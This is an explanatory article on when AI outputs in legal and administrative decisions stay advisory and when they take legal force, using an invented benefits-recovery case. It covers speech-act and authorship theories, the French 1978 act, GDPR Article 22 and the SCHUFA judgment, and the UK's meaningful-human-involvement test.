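# Human adoption of AI outputs in legal decisions: advisory systems, qualified officials and attributable sign-off

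## What does it mean for an AI system's legal output to be advisory only?

An AI system's legal output is advisory only when it has no legal effect until an official with the power to decide adopts it. The system may draft a judgment, sort an application into a legal category, score a risk or recommend an outcome, but its output alone doesn't change anyone's rights. The idea applies to courts and public administration, where officials decide about benefits, taxes, permits and disputes, often in very large numbers. Turbék's *Artificial Intelligence and Justice* argues for a strict version in courts, where no AI output should ever bind anyone and the reasons for each judicial decision must be the judge's own intellectual work.

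The arrangement has no settled name. The most common term, "human in the loop", does not specify what the human does. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a "panoply of roles" that regulators might have in mind. Scott Schlegel, a judge who has often used the phrase, now worries that it has become a catchphrase, and argues in *Beyond “Human in the Loop”* that it leaves out experience, which matters. "Qualified human in the loop" adds a requirement about who the person is, but it has no agreed legal definition either.

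### The basic terms

Part of the vocabulary goes back to *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913). Hohfeld separated operative facts, which under the applicable rules "suffice to change legal relations", from evidential facts, which only give some ground for inferring another fact. Earning more than a statutory limit is an operative fact because the law attaches a consequence to it, while a payslip is an evidential fact that helps show what someone earned. Hohfeld also described legal power, a person's control over a change in legal relations. For example, a sheriff who holds a writ of execution can sell a debtor's property, but a neighbour who followed the same steps would not change who owns it.

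A legally operative step is a step in a legal procedure that changes someone's rights, duties or position, or establishes a finding on which such a change depends. An advisory output is a draft, score, classification or recommendation that has no legal effect of its own. An official adopts an output by making it their own decision and giving it legal effect. Adoption is an exercise of what Hohfeld called a legal power, so an official who lacks that power cannot adopt an output. A decision is attributable when it can be traced to a named person who had the power to make it and who answers for the result. A qualified official has that legal power, knows the law, understands the system, and has enough independence and time to accept or reject what it produces.

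Whether an AI system's output is advisory depends on its legal effect, not its label. The leading European case on this point, *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981), concerned competition law. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul a statement of objections, the document in which the European Commission sets out a suspected breach. The court held that a measure can be challenged if it has binding legal effects that clearly alter the applicant's legal position, and that its form is in principle immaterial. The statement of objections failed that test. It showed IBM that it risked a fine, but the court regarded this as a consequence of fact and not of law. The court contrasted the statement with another kind of Commission notice, which took away a company's existing protection against fines. By the same reasoning, if payments stop whenever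 a score crosses a threshold, the score has legal effect, even if the agency labels it a "recommendation".

### A decision to reclaim overpaid benefits

In an invented case, Anna Berg receives a benefit of €800 a month. Under the statute, she can earn €500 a month without losing any of it, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro she earns above that. She declared earnings of €500. Payroll records later show that her employer paid her €900 a month for six months, made up of €700 in wages and €200 to refund travel costs. The statute requires claimants to report a rise in income. The agency can recover only what it overpaid while the claimant was in breach of that duty, and it may waive a debt that would cause hardship. A file note dated the end of the second month records a phone call in which Berg mentioned extra hours.

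The agency has to take six steps.

| Step | Question in Berg's case | What an AI system could supply | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish income | What did the employer pay, and when? | Matched payroll records, with gaps and contradictions marked | Fixes a finding |
| Classify it under the statute | Do travel refunds count as income? | A proposed category, with the provisions and earlier decisions behind it | Fixes a finding |
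| Find a breach of the duty to report | Was the phone call a report? | A timeline of contacts and a draft finding | Fixes a finding on which recovery depends |
| Compute the debt | How much, for which months? | The calculation | Fixes the amount |
| Decide on a waiver | Would repayment cause hardship? | A summary of her finances and a recommendation | Ends the debt, if the agency grants the waiver |
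| Issue the notice with reasons | What must she pay, and why? | A draft letter | Creates the duty to pay and starts the time for appeal |

All six steps are legally operative, though in different ways. Only a waiver and the notice change Berg's position by themselves, and a court that followed the IBM judgment would probably treat the earlier findings as preparatory. The definition used here includes those findings because they determine what the notice will demand. If travel refunds count as income, the agency overpaid (900 − 500) × 0.5 = €200 a month, or €1,200 over six months. If they do not, it overpaid (700 − 500) × 0.5 = €100 a month, or €600. If the refunds do not count and the phone call was a valid report, the breach lasted two months and the debt is €200. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, so someone who checks only the sum will miss the differences, which come from the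 classification of the refunds and the finding of a breach.

Other work, such as fetching payroll files, transcribing calls or formatting the letter, has no legal effect. Selecting Berg's file matters more. Perhaps a program compared declarations with payroll data and flagged hers. The flag didn't change her rights, but the six steps would not have begun without it. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, studied the public lists in which American federal agencies describe their AI systems, and found many that score, rank or flag cases. One model at the Social Security Administration identifies disability claims that are highly likely to be approved, so that staff can decide them quickly. Other models flag claims that probably contain an error. Such sorting influences outcomes before anyone reviews the case, even where a human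 makes every final decision.

A system can offer something at each of the six steps, but it may give an answer when it should ask a question. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with training materials from Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. They wrote cases where the claimant was clearly eligible, cases where the claimant was clearly ineligible, and cases that lacked a fact the law requires. Under their rule, a system should decide only when it has the facts needed to assess every legal requirement. Four leading AI platforms, given the relevant statutes and official guidance, averaged 15% accuracy on the cases with missing facts because they decided eligibility when they should have deferred. More elaborate prompts made them defer too often, even on clear cases. A method that forced the model to list missing information before deciding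 reached 89% accuracy overall.

The difference matters in practice for Berg. If the payroll file shows only a monthly total of €900, a good draft states that the breakdown is missing. A poor one classifies the whole sum as income, as confidently as if the breakdown were there, so the official has no sign that anything is missing.

### The same case under four arrangements

Under full automation, the system carries out all six steps and sends the notice. Suppose it reads the payroll total, treats every payment as income, and finds no entry in the database field for reports of income and no request for a waiver. Berg receives a demand for €1,200, and no official has seen her file. Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system worked in a broadly similar way. Afane and colleagues report that it falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence, and that many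 lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

Under final sign-off, the system prepares the same notice for €1,200, and one caseworker approves or rejects the finished document. The caseworker can open the file and find the phone note, but nothing in the procedure prompts them to do so. Working conditions can make this check even less likely. Avola is a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers, and the public algorithm register stresses that it makes no decisions automatically, since the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) records a participant's objection that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers make that final decision. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality assurance staff then check, which makes disagreeing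 more work than agreeing. The European Union's data protection supervisor considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025).

With stepwise adoption, the official decides each operative step separately, and the system works out later steps only from findings the official has already adopted. The official checks the payroll lines and adopts €900 as the sum paid. The system proposes counting all of it, but the official excludes the travel refunds, which reduces the overpayment to €100 a month. The timeline of contacts shows the phone note, and the official accepts the call as a report. That leaves a debt of €200, so the official considers waiving €200 instead of €1,200. The notice goes out under the official's name, and the file holds six decisions that Berg or a court can examine one by one. Stepwise adoption doesn't guarantee this outcome,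 because an official in a hurry can approve six proposals as blindly as one. Reviewing all six honestly also takes more time than signing once.

Under automation with human review on appeal, the €1,200 notice takes effect at once, and a human considers the case only if Berg objects. *Judge AI* (2026), which compares language models with human judges, describes a possible system like this for low-stakes disputes that a mechanical application of rules can resolve. Judges would review the results much as they now review administrative action. A careful reviewer may well reduce the debt to €200 on appeal. But Berg must first suspect that travel refunds do not count as income and object before the time limit runs out, or the incorrect debt stands.

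Only final sign-off and stepwise adoption keep the output advisory. Under full automation or automation with an appeal, the output has legal force as soon as the notice is sent, regardless of what a human does later.

### Why authorities want the help and keep the decision

Agencies want these systems mainly for efficiency. The American inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Das and colleagues found that agencies justified their systems mostly by gains in time, cost, workload, accuracy or consistency, and that few mentioned fairness. One Justice Department entry described offices "already operating lean".

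The pressure is worst in unemployment insurance. State systems broke down when claims surged during the pandemic, and Afane and colleagues locate the bottleneck in establishing facts, such as why a claimant left a job and whether the employer's account is accurate. Skilled staff are hard to replace. A claims processor in California said he still passed questions to senior colleagues because he had been there for only 17 years. Agencies that rely on such staff miss their deadlines, but automating the work risks breaking rules meant to ensure human judgment.

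Another attraction of AI systems is consistency. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an agency could test and correct one or a few central systems far more rigorously than thousands of human adjudicators, since reversing one biased adjudicator on appeal does little for the other cases. This argument supports letting the system decide high-volume, low-discretion cases, which goes well beyond giving advice.

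Many authorities nevertheless use AI only for advice. Colorado's agency has piloted AI tools to help its adjudicators work faster and more accurately, and does not present them as replacements. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country where AI has replaced human judges, and cites an official Estonian statement denying that Estonia is developing an AI judge. One reason for this restraint, given in *Judge AI*, is that the social consensus behind today's answers may break down, and human judges should still have ultimate control if it does. Another is that nobody can hold an AI system legally liable, so accountability falls on the person through whom its output takes effect.

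Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether there is such a person. In the 2024 American inventory, more than 60% of entries had "no" as the answer to whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The 2025 inventory no longer included the question.

### The French law of 1978

Lawmakers were restricting the weight of computer results in legal decisions long before present-day AI. Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces that country's first standards for public algorithms to the data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 of the definitive text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers only automatic processing that defines the profile or personality of the person concerned, a limit that short summaries of the act omit. A court decision appraising human conduct may not have such processing as its basis ("pour fondement"), while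 an administrative or private decision of that kind may not have it as its sole basis ("pour seul fondement"). The English version that the French Ministry of Justice approved, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), keeps this distinction between "based on" and "based solely on".

On its face, the rule for courts barred judges from basing a judgment on a personality profile, even if they had studied it carefully and signed the result. This is stricter than advisory-only use. Administrators could consider a profile as long as something else also supported the decision. That is closer to advisory use, although Article 2 did not require a named official to examine or adopt the profile. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

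The act would have protected Berg less than its reputation suggests, because her case begins with an agency rather than a court, and reading payroll records or computing a debt does not define anyone's personality. If a system had scored her as the kind of person who conceals income, the agency could not have found a breach of duty on that score alone, and a court hearing the dispute could not have based its judgment on it. According to activeMind.legal's *Automated decision-making under French data protection law*, later versions of the act have kept the bar on such court decisions, but individual administrative decisions are now generally exempt from the ban on automation, provided they do not involve special categories of personal data and the agency gives the people concerned additional information.

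## Why should only a human official be able to give an output legal force?

There are four main arguments for allowing only human officials to give an output legal force. A legal decision may be an act that a machine cannot perform, perhaps only an appointed person can act for the public, someone must be accountable for the decision, and people may have a claim to be judged by a person. Each argument implies a different requirement for the official. Some require only a signature from the right person, while others require the official to have thought about the case.

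### A judgment as a speech act

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in lectures at Harvard in 1955 that people often do things by speaking, as when they make a promise or pronounce a couple married. He distinguished three acts within one utterance. When a judge announces, "The defendant must pay the claimant €5,000," the locutionary act is uttering that sentence with its ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is ordering payment, which the judge does in uttering the sentence. The perlocutionary act is what the judge brings about by uttering it, such as getting the defendant to pay or alarming other companies with similar contracts.

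Words alone don't determine which illocutionary act someone performs. Harris and McKinney's *Speech-Act Theory* gives the example "You can't park your car there", which could describe a local bylaw, issue a command, or be a joke or a line in a play. A law student who reads out the judge's sentence in a mock trial performs the same locutionary act as the judge, but the student's words don't make anyone owe €5,000.

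The student's sentence lacks legal effect. As van den Hoven explains in *Legal Effect*, a legal norm links the judge's words to the duty to pay; the words don't physically cause the duty or logically imply it. The norm applies once the words meet certain conditions, such as who speaks, in what office and by what procedure.

In 2026 this reasoning was applied to generative AI. A language model can produce the wording of a judgment, a statute or a contract, so it can supply the locution. Its text can also have perlocutionary effects, for instance when a lawyer changes strategy after reading it. But the illocutionary act depends on authority, procedure and shared recognition, and a model holds no office. On this argument, AI may help with the wording, but authorised humans must perform every binding act. Suppose the benefits agency mistakenly sends a draft notice to Anna Berg, the claimant in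 the earlier example, and she pays. The draft affected her behaviour but created no duty to pay.

This describes existing law well but gives little reason to keep it that way. The model cannot issue the notice because no rule authorises it to, and a legislature could write one. A deeming rule, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision although no official considered the case, does roughly that. Whether such a rule could succeed depends partly on what an illocutionary act is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* describes a long-running dispute between conventionalists and intentionalists. If convention is enough, a legislature can extend it to a machine. But if the speaker must also intend the act, a machine without intentions cannot perform it, even if a statute authorises it to.

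### Deciding in the public's name

A state cannot read a file or sign a letter, so it acts through people the law appoints. Only they hold what Hohfeld called legal power, no matter how well someone else might calculate Berg's debt. Accordingly, the law and policy site Just Security lists a right to duly authorised decisions separately from the rights to be heard and to receive an impartial and reasonable decision.

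Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, go further, arguing that a decision made by an algorithm cannot count as made in the public's name. They also argue that extensive use of AI in place of officials undermines the public's authorship of its own decisions. *Can AI-Based Decisions be Genuinely Public?* (2024) makes the same argument, with punishment, parole and welfare payments among its examples. If the argument is right, a statute authorising a system to decide would not make the system's decisions the public's own.

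One reply is that elected legislators can choose to act through a machine, just as they can through officials. This is persuasive for rules that leave nothing to decide. A traffic light, for example, changes what drivers may lawfully do, and nobody regards its signals as private. The reply is weaker where a system has to choose between two readings of a statute, as with Berg's travel refunds, because neither the legislators nor anyone they appointed made that choice.

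The argument from public authority implies that an appointed person must make the decision, but not how carefully that person must consider it. An official who approves a hundred drafts unread holds the right office, but it is hard to see how this gives the public a closer connection to the decisions.

### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas (2024) opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* with a passage in which Plato compares two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribing without explanation and hurrying to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, and he asks about the illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Both might choose the same medicine, but only the second treats the patient as someone owed an explanation.

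Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, describes a woman who contests a fine in a small-claims court. A system could process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and return a correct written result. But at a hearing she is also promised that someone will listen to her, explain what they made of her arguments, and take responsibility for the reasons.

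Meliniotis's *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) examines whether English courts should enforce an AI system's ruling in a construction dispute. A central question is what it means to stand behind a decision. Meliniotis separates liability from responsibility. Judges and arbitrators are rarely liable in damages for bad decisions, so that they can decide without fear. They are still responsible, because by signing they undertake to answer for the reasoning and the result. A developer might pay for a system's mistakes, but Meliniotis considers it a legal fiction to call the developer responsible for the judgment.

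Answerability requires less than it first appears to. It cannot mean paying compensation, because human decision-makers seldom pay it. It cannot strictly require reasons either, since parties to an arbitration may agree to do without them and English courts will generally still enforce the award. Meliniotis is left with two minimum conditions. A human author must take responsibility for the outcome, and the courts must supervise the process enough for the result to count as a legal determination. Wisdom and empathy improve a decision, but it can be legitimate without them.

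A sceptic may say that such ownership is only symbolic, and that human judges often find their reasons after reaching their conclusions. Meliniotis replies that a judge can take criticism, disclose a conflict of interest and decide differently next time. Human bias is also spread across many people, whereas a single system repeats its bias in every case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact, reasoning that an agency can test and correct a single system more rigorously. Central testing may reduce errors overall, but it doesn't give the losing party a person who made the judgment.

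The timing of consent matters too. Meliniotis thinks a court should enforce a settlement that two companies reach after reading a system's proposed outcome, but should not enforce a promise they made in advance to accept whatever the system decides. Companies do agree to pay interest tied to the Bank of England's base rate without knowing what it will be, but the rate is a published fact, and finding it does not involve weighing rival claims. No reported English case has yet tested a promise to obey an AI system. Applied to public officials, the distinction suggests that an agency head who approved all of next year's notices in advance would not have adopted any of them.

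English practice is already less strict in small matters. In the courts' online service for money claims, an algorithm orders the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay. A judge may reconsider the instalments if a party is dissatisfied.

Requiring a human author may also rule out advisory uses of AI. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for some construction cases, which summarises the parties' claims and drafts an award. The parties confirm the summary, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it. Meliniotis objects that the summary determines which delays and notices seem important, that later reasoning tends to stay within that frame, and that over time the human goes from writing decisions to editing them, and then to merely publishing them. Meliniotis would therefore let AI do clerical work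 and help word conclusions that the decision-maker has already reached, but not summarise submissions, identify issues, weigh evidence or generate the substance of the reasons.

By that standard, Berg's caseworker could not use a proposed classification of the travel refunds, or even a summary of Berg's finances. Yet Meliniotis also writes that machine output cannot merit enforcement "unless it is adopted and owned by a person", which implies that adoption can sometimes be enough. The two positions are consistent only if adopting an output means working through the question again. That would protect the official's authorship but use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

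### Being judged by a person

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley asks whether this includes a right to a human judge. The chapter proposes interpreting Article 6 in the light of human dignity, which it takes to include protection from dehumanisation. A person judged by AI might not be heard, and might not receive human judgment or empathy. Lefley concludes that this interpretation strongly suggests a need to keep human judges at the core of the process.

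Another version of the argument concerns equality between the judge and the person judged. Avery cites Joshua Davis, who argues that only someone bound by the law should judge others under it. A judge who rules on a tax dispute also pays taxes and may one day need to rely on the same rule, but an AI system has no comparable stake.

If the argument from dignity is right, the official has to give the person a hearing as well as sign the decision. Someone has to read the note of Berg's phone call and consider what repayment would do to her. Delay weakens the argument. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and a litigant who waits years for a human judge may not feel treated with dignity. The argument also seems strongest for trials, where people expect to be heard, and weaker for an agency that has to recalculate thousands of payments after a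 rule change.

### Law without an author

One reply to these arguments is that only results matter. Tasioulas sets out this reply, then questions it. The American law professor Eugene Volokh would accept AI judges if their opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as often as human judges' opinions do. It would not matter whether the system followed legal rules internally, as long as its decisions conformed to them. Richard Susskind, who writes on the future of courts, uses the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that machines must copy the way people work. Cass Sunstein adds that algorithms can remove noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments, as when a judge decides differently after a football team's defeat. Even if these points show that AI decisions could be good, it does not yet follow that they could be law.

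Many legal philosophers believe that an authority creates law only by intending to create it, and that interpreting a law means looking for what its author intended. In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) argue that language models have no intentions, so on this view nothing a model writes could be law. Yet an act written by ChatGPT became law in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, generated the text with a 49-word prompt and told nobody where it came from before the 35-member council adopted it. He revealed its origin in November 2023.

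A person who prompts a model to write a statute can supply only some of the intention behind the text. Rabanos and Spaić distinguish three kinds of intention. A type intention aims at a kind of thing, such as a rulebook, a token intention aims at one particular rulebook with particular content, and a causal intention aims at changing how people behave. The prompter can intend to make law and to change behaviour, but has no token intention behind the wording, because the model chose the words. A court that asked what the author meant by a particular phrase would therefore find no answer.

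Rabanos and Spaić therefore consider giving up the requirement of intention, and they find support in three theories.

- **Artefact theory.** An artefact is usually defined as an object that someone makes on purpose, for some use. Some theorists hold that an object's function can come from how people use it, whatever its maker had in mind. If so, a text can be law because a community uses it to regulate behaviour.
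- **Olivecrona's independent imperatives.** Karl Olivecrona denied that laws are commands. A command passes between two people, often face to face, and its force depends largely on who gives it. Citizens have no such relationship with the people who passed a statute, perhaps long ago. They respond to the text because it has gone through certain formalities and carries the label "law", whatever its makers wanted.
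- **Poggi's account of legislative intention.** Francesca Poggi keeps some intention but reduces its content. Legislators intend to take part in a procedure and to accept its result as law, so a legislature can intend to approve a text. Poggi finds no shared intention that the text should express one particular norm. Readers assume such an intention because their practice of interpretation depends on it.

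One thought experiment bears on all three theories. A tribe finds a book of rules, holds a meeting and decides to live by it. Later one member discovers that cats jumping on typewriters produced the text and a person collected whatever seemed sensible. The member tells the tribe that it has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think it still does. They conclude that the output of a language model can count as law if it functions as law, and they leave open whether legal systems should recognise it. *Artificial Meaning* describes a related case, in which an imaginary AI writes the rules for a hugely complex transport junction, and sketches how such rules could carry meaning.

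This is a strong case against the need for a human author, and it would still hold if a later AI system had intentions. The case against requiring human adoption is weaker. The tribe held a meeting and the council held a vote, so in both examples people gave the text its force after it was written. The intention Poggi describes, to take part in a procedure, is also a human one. Besides, a community can come to accept a general rule through long use, but Berg's notice concerns one person and takes effect at once.

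Still, the tribe could have decided in advance to obey whatever the typewriters produced next, and nothing in Olivecrona's theory would prevent that from working. Rabanos and Spaić point out that legal authority always depends on a norm that confers it. A legal system that gives this authority only to humans has made a choice that needs reasons beyond the nature of legal texts.

### When a signature is enough

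If a recognised procedure is what gives a text its force, an official who signs without reading may still produce a binding decision. Austin's account of how speech acts fail suggests the same. In what he called a misfire, the attempt is void, for instance because the speaker was the wrong person or left out part of the procedure. In an abuse, the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin* explains that an abuse is defective but succeeds, so an insincere promise, for example, is still a promise.

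If a temporary worker with no power to decide signs the notice demanding €1,200 from Berg, the notice misfires and Berg owes nothing under it. If an authorised caseworker signs the same notice unread, that looks more like an abuse, and the notice binds Berg until someone overturns it. The line between the two is not always clear, because a statute might make personal consideration of the file part of the procedure, and then the unread notice misfires as well. Courts have had to rule on decisions that nobody really made, and much depends on what the relevant law required. Speech act theory can describe either kind of law, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

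Requiring meaningful review, by someone who can detect an error and is free to depart from the output, therefore needs a justification other than validity. One is answerability, since a caseworker cannot honestly defend a finding they never considered. Another is dignity, at least where the person affected has something to say. A more practical reason is protection against error. law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) describes a case in which an education department's reply to a father relied on a circular that an AI tool had invented. The judges objected only to using AI without proper checks, not to using it at all. They also noted that a citizen is less likely than a public body to discover that a decision rests on a false output.

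This reason holds whatever one thinks about machines and intentions, but it weakens as systems make fewer errors. Meliniotis expects objections based on invented sources and similar faults to be short-lived, and so bases the case for human judges on responsibility instead.

The reason for requiring a human official affects how an agency should organise the work. If the only concern is validity, the official need not adopt each step separately, because one authorised signature at the end can give the whole notice legal force. The reason to adopt each step separately is that Berg's debt depends on both the classification of her travel refunds and the finding of a breach, so the official should be able to answer for both.

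### Could an AI that reasoned perfectly make law?

The "hard problem" of artificial legal intelligence, as Avery calls it, is whether AI output would have the legitimacy of law made by people even if AI copied human legal reasoning perfectly. The name adapts a distinction by the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the hard problem of explaining conscious experience. Bias, opacity and inaccuracy are easy problems in this sense because people can imagine what a solution would look like, though they may be very difficult to solve in practice.

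Avery gives two kinds of reasons for doubt. The first concerns deliberation. In a tradition from Aristotle to Jürgen Habermas, law gets its authority from people reasoning together about how to live, so a text that bypasses this process lacks something, however good it is. The second concerns the first-person point of view. A judge can hold a reason as their own, feel its force and accept blame for acting on it. John Searle's Chinese Room illustrates the worry that AI cannot. In this thought experiment, a person in a closed room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following an English rulebook for matching symbols. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. Avery acknowledges objections to this second argument, including Daniel Dennett's view that human consciousness may itself be a kind of illusion and the possibility that AI is conscious in a way nobody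 has yet recognised.

Legal positivists hold that law's validity depends on its source and not its merits, so for them a text is law if an authorised procedure produced it. Avery responds that this settles whether the text is valid, but not whether the people it governs would see it as legitimate. On this reading, Avery disagrees with Rabanos and Spaić less than it seems, because they ask whether a machine's text can count as law, while Avery asks whether people would have the same grounds to respect it.

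Avery tries to connect the two questions with an analogy. Avery imagines two identical apples, only one of which strikes anyone as food, and suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that the other is not an apple. The analogy is doubtful, because people who lose their appetite on hearing that a robot picked an apple have learned something about themselves, but the apple hasn't changed.

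Avery also reports an earlier experiment in which participants considered a court ruling on the permitted use of a public park. The ruling's text was the same in all three versions, but in one the court worked alone, in another AI helped with the research, and in the third AI did the research and drafting and the court only approved the result. Participants gave the AI-drafted ruling significantly less moral authority, thought it less able to shape moral beliefs, and associated it less with society's norms. Using AI only for research had a similar but smaller effect, and a parallel experiment with legislation found the same pattern.

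These results are a problem for advisory systems, because a human approved the ruling in every version and that did not restore its standing. But participants may simply have suspected that an AI-drafted ruling contained mistakes they couldn't see, so the results do not show that human authorship makes law legitimate. Avery concedes that the studies are few and the samples modest. Avery discusses the objection that courts already using AI have seen no measurable loss of public trust, and replies that adoption is at an early stage and often hidden from the public. Rosário in Porto Alegre also kept quiet, believing that the proposal would never have reached a vote if the other councillors had known who wrote it.

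## Which laws already require a human decision?

European data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement, and court rules in several countries allow only judges to decide cases. Some public administration statutes, however, let a computer's output take effect even if no official has seen the case. An output that no official has read may therefore be unlawful in one place, advisory in another and binding in a third.

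### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike the French act of 1978, the article is not limited to personal profiles, so its wording also covers an ordinary program that matches payroll records and issues demands for payment.

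An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

For a benefits agency like the one reclaiming money from Anna Berg, the most important exception is for decisions authorised by law. A national parliament could allow the agency to send her notice without an official's involvement. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for the contract and consent exceptions: the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. But the Court of Justice (CJEU) required the same safeguards for decisions authorised by law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the leading judgment on the article. A parliament can therefore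 delay human involvement until after the decision, but it must still give Berg the right to obtain it.

The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The phrase "right not to be subject" could otherwise be read to mean that people must object before the rule protects them. If no exception covered Berg's notice, the agency would be breaking the law even if she never complained.

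### How a credit score became a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

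Any maker of an advisory system could offer the same defence. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to the Wiesbaden administrative court. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision, given that lenders drew strongly on it.

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are all met, and the court went through them in order.

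1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word. The court noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and that recital 71, an explanatory passage in the preamble, says a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Here the court considered how SCHUFA produced the score, and not how the lender used it. Everyone agreed that the calculation was automated profiling, so this condition was met. It made no difference whether an employee at the lender later looked at the application.
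3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank gave the refusal.

The court also argued that a narrower reading would let companies evade the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The lender might have to explain the score, but it generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would then generally be unable to get an explanation from either company.

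SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. Germany had a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted it was sufficient, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### What the judgment means for an agency's advisory tool

Under the IBM test, only binding legal effects count, but in SCHUFA the court refused to treat the score as merely preparatory, because Article 22 also covers significant practical effects. The two rulings are compatible because IBM concerned which measures a company can ask a court to annul, while SCHUFA concerned protection against automated processing. An output can therefore be a "decision" under data protection law even if it has no binding legal effect and is accurately described as advisory.

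If Berg's agency labels the system's proposed debt of €1,200 a recommendation, and caseworkers approve such proposals in almost every case, the proposal may itself be the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA. Extending the judgment this far is an inference, because the court tied its argument about evasion to situations with three parties, and an agency that runs its own tool can't say that somebody else holds the explanation. A court could also ask more directly whether the caseworker contributed enough to stop the agency's own notice from being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

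Neither route sets a numerical threshold. The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether review was careful. If 97 of every 100 proposals are correct, a careful caseworker will approve those 97, and a careless one will approve all 100. They differ only on the three wrong proposals, so an agency that wants to show real review needs evidence of how its caseworkers handle wrong proposals.

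An unadopted output is harmless under Article 22 while nobody relies on it, but it may become an unlawful decision if officials routinely follow it. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, and the person affected can claim compensation. These sanctions are weaker against public bodies. Member states may exempt public authorities from the fines, as Germany does, and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. The GDPR also doesn't void a notice that an agency automated unlawfully; national administrative law determines what happens to it.

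The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the structural changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, as Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two will then negotiate, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

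### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

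The British wording sounds stricter than the EU's but has less effect, because Britain generally allows significant decisions that are solely automated, while the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies. The main British restriction concerns sensitive data, and another excludes decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes approved in advance. Otherwise the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. While the bill was before Parliament, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that it removed the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is used.

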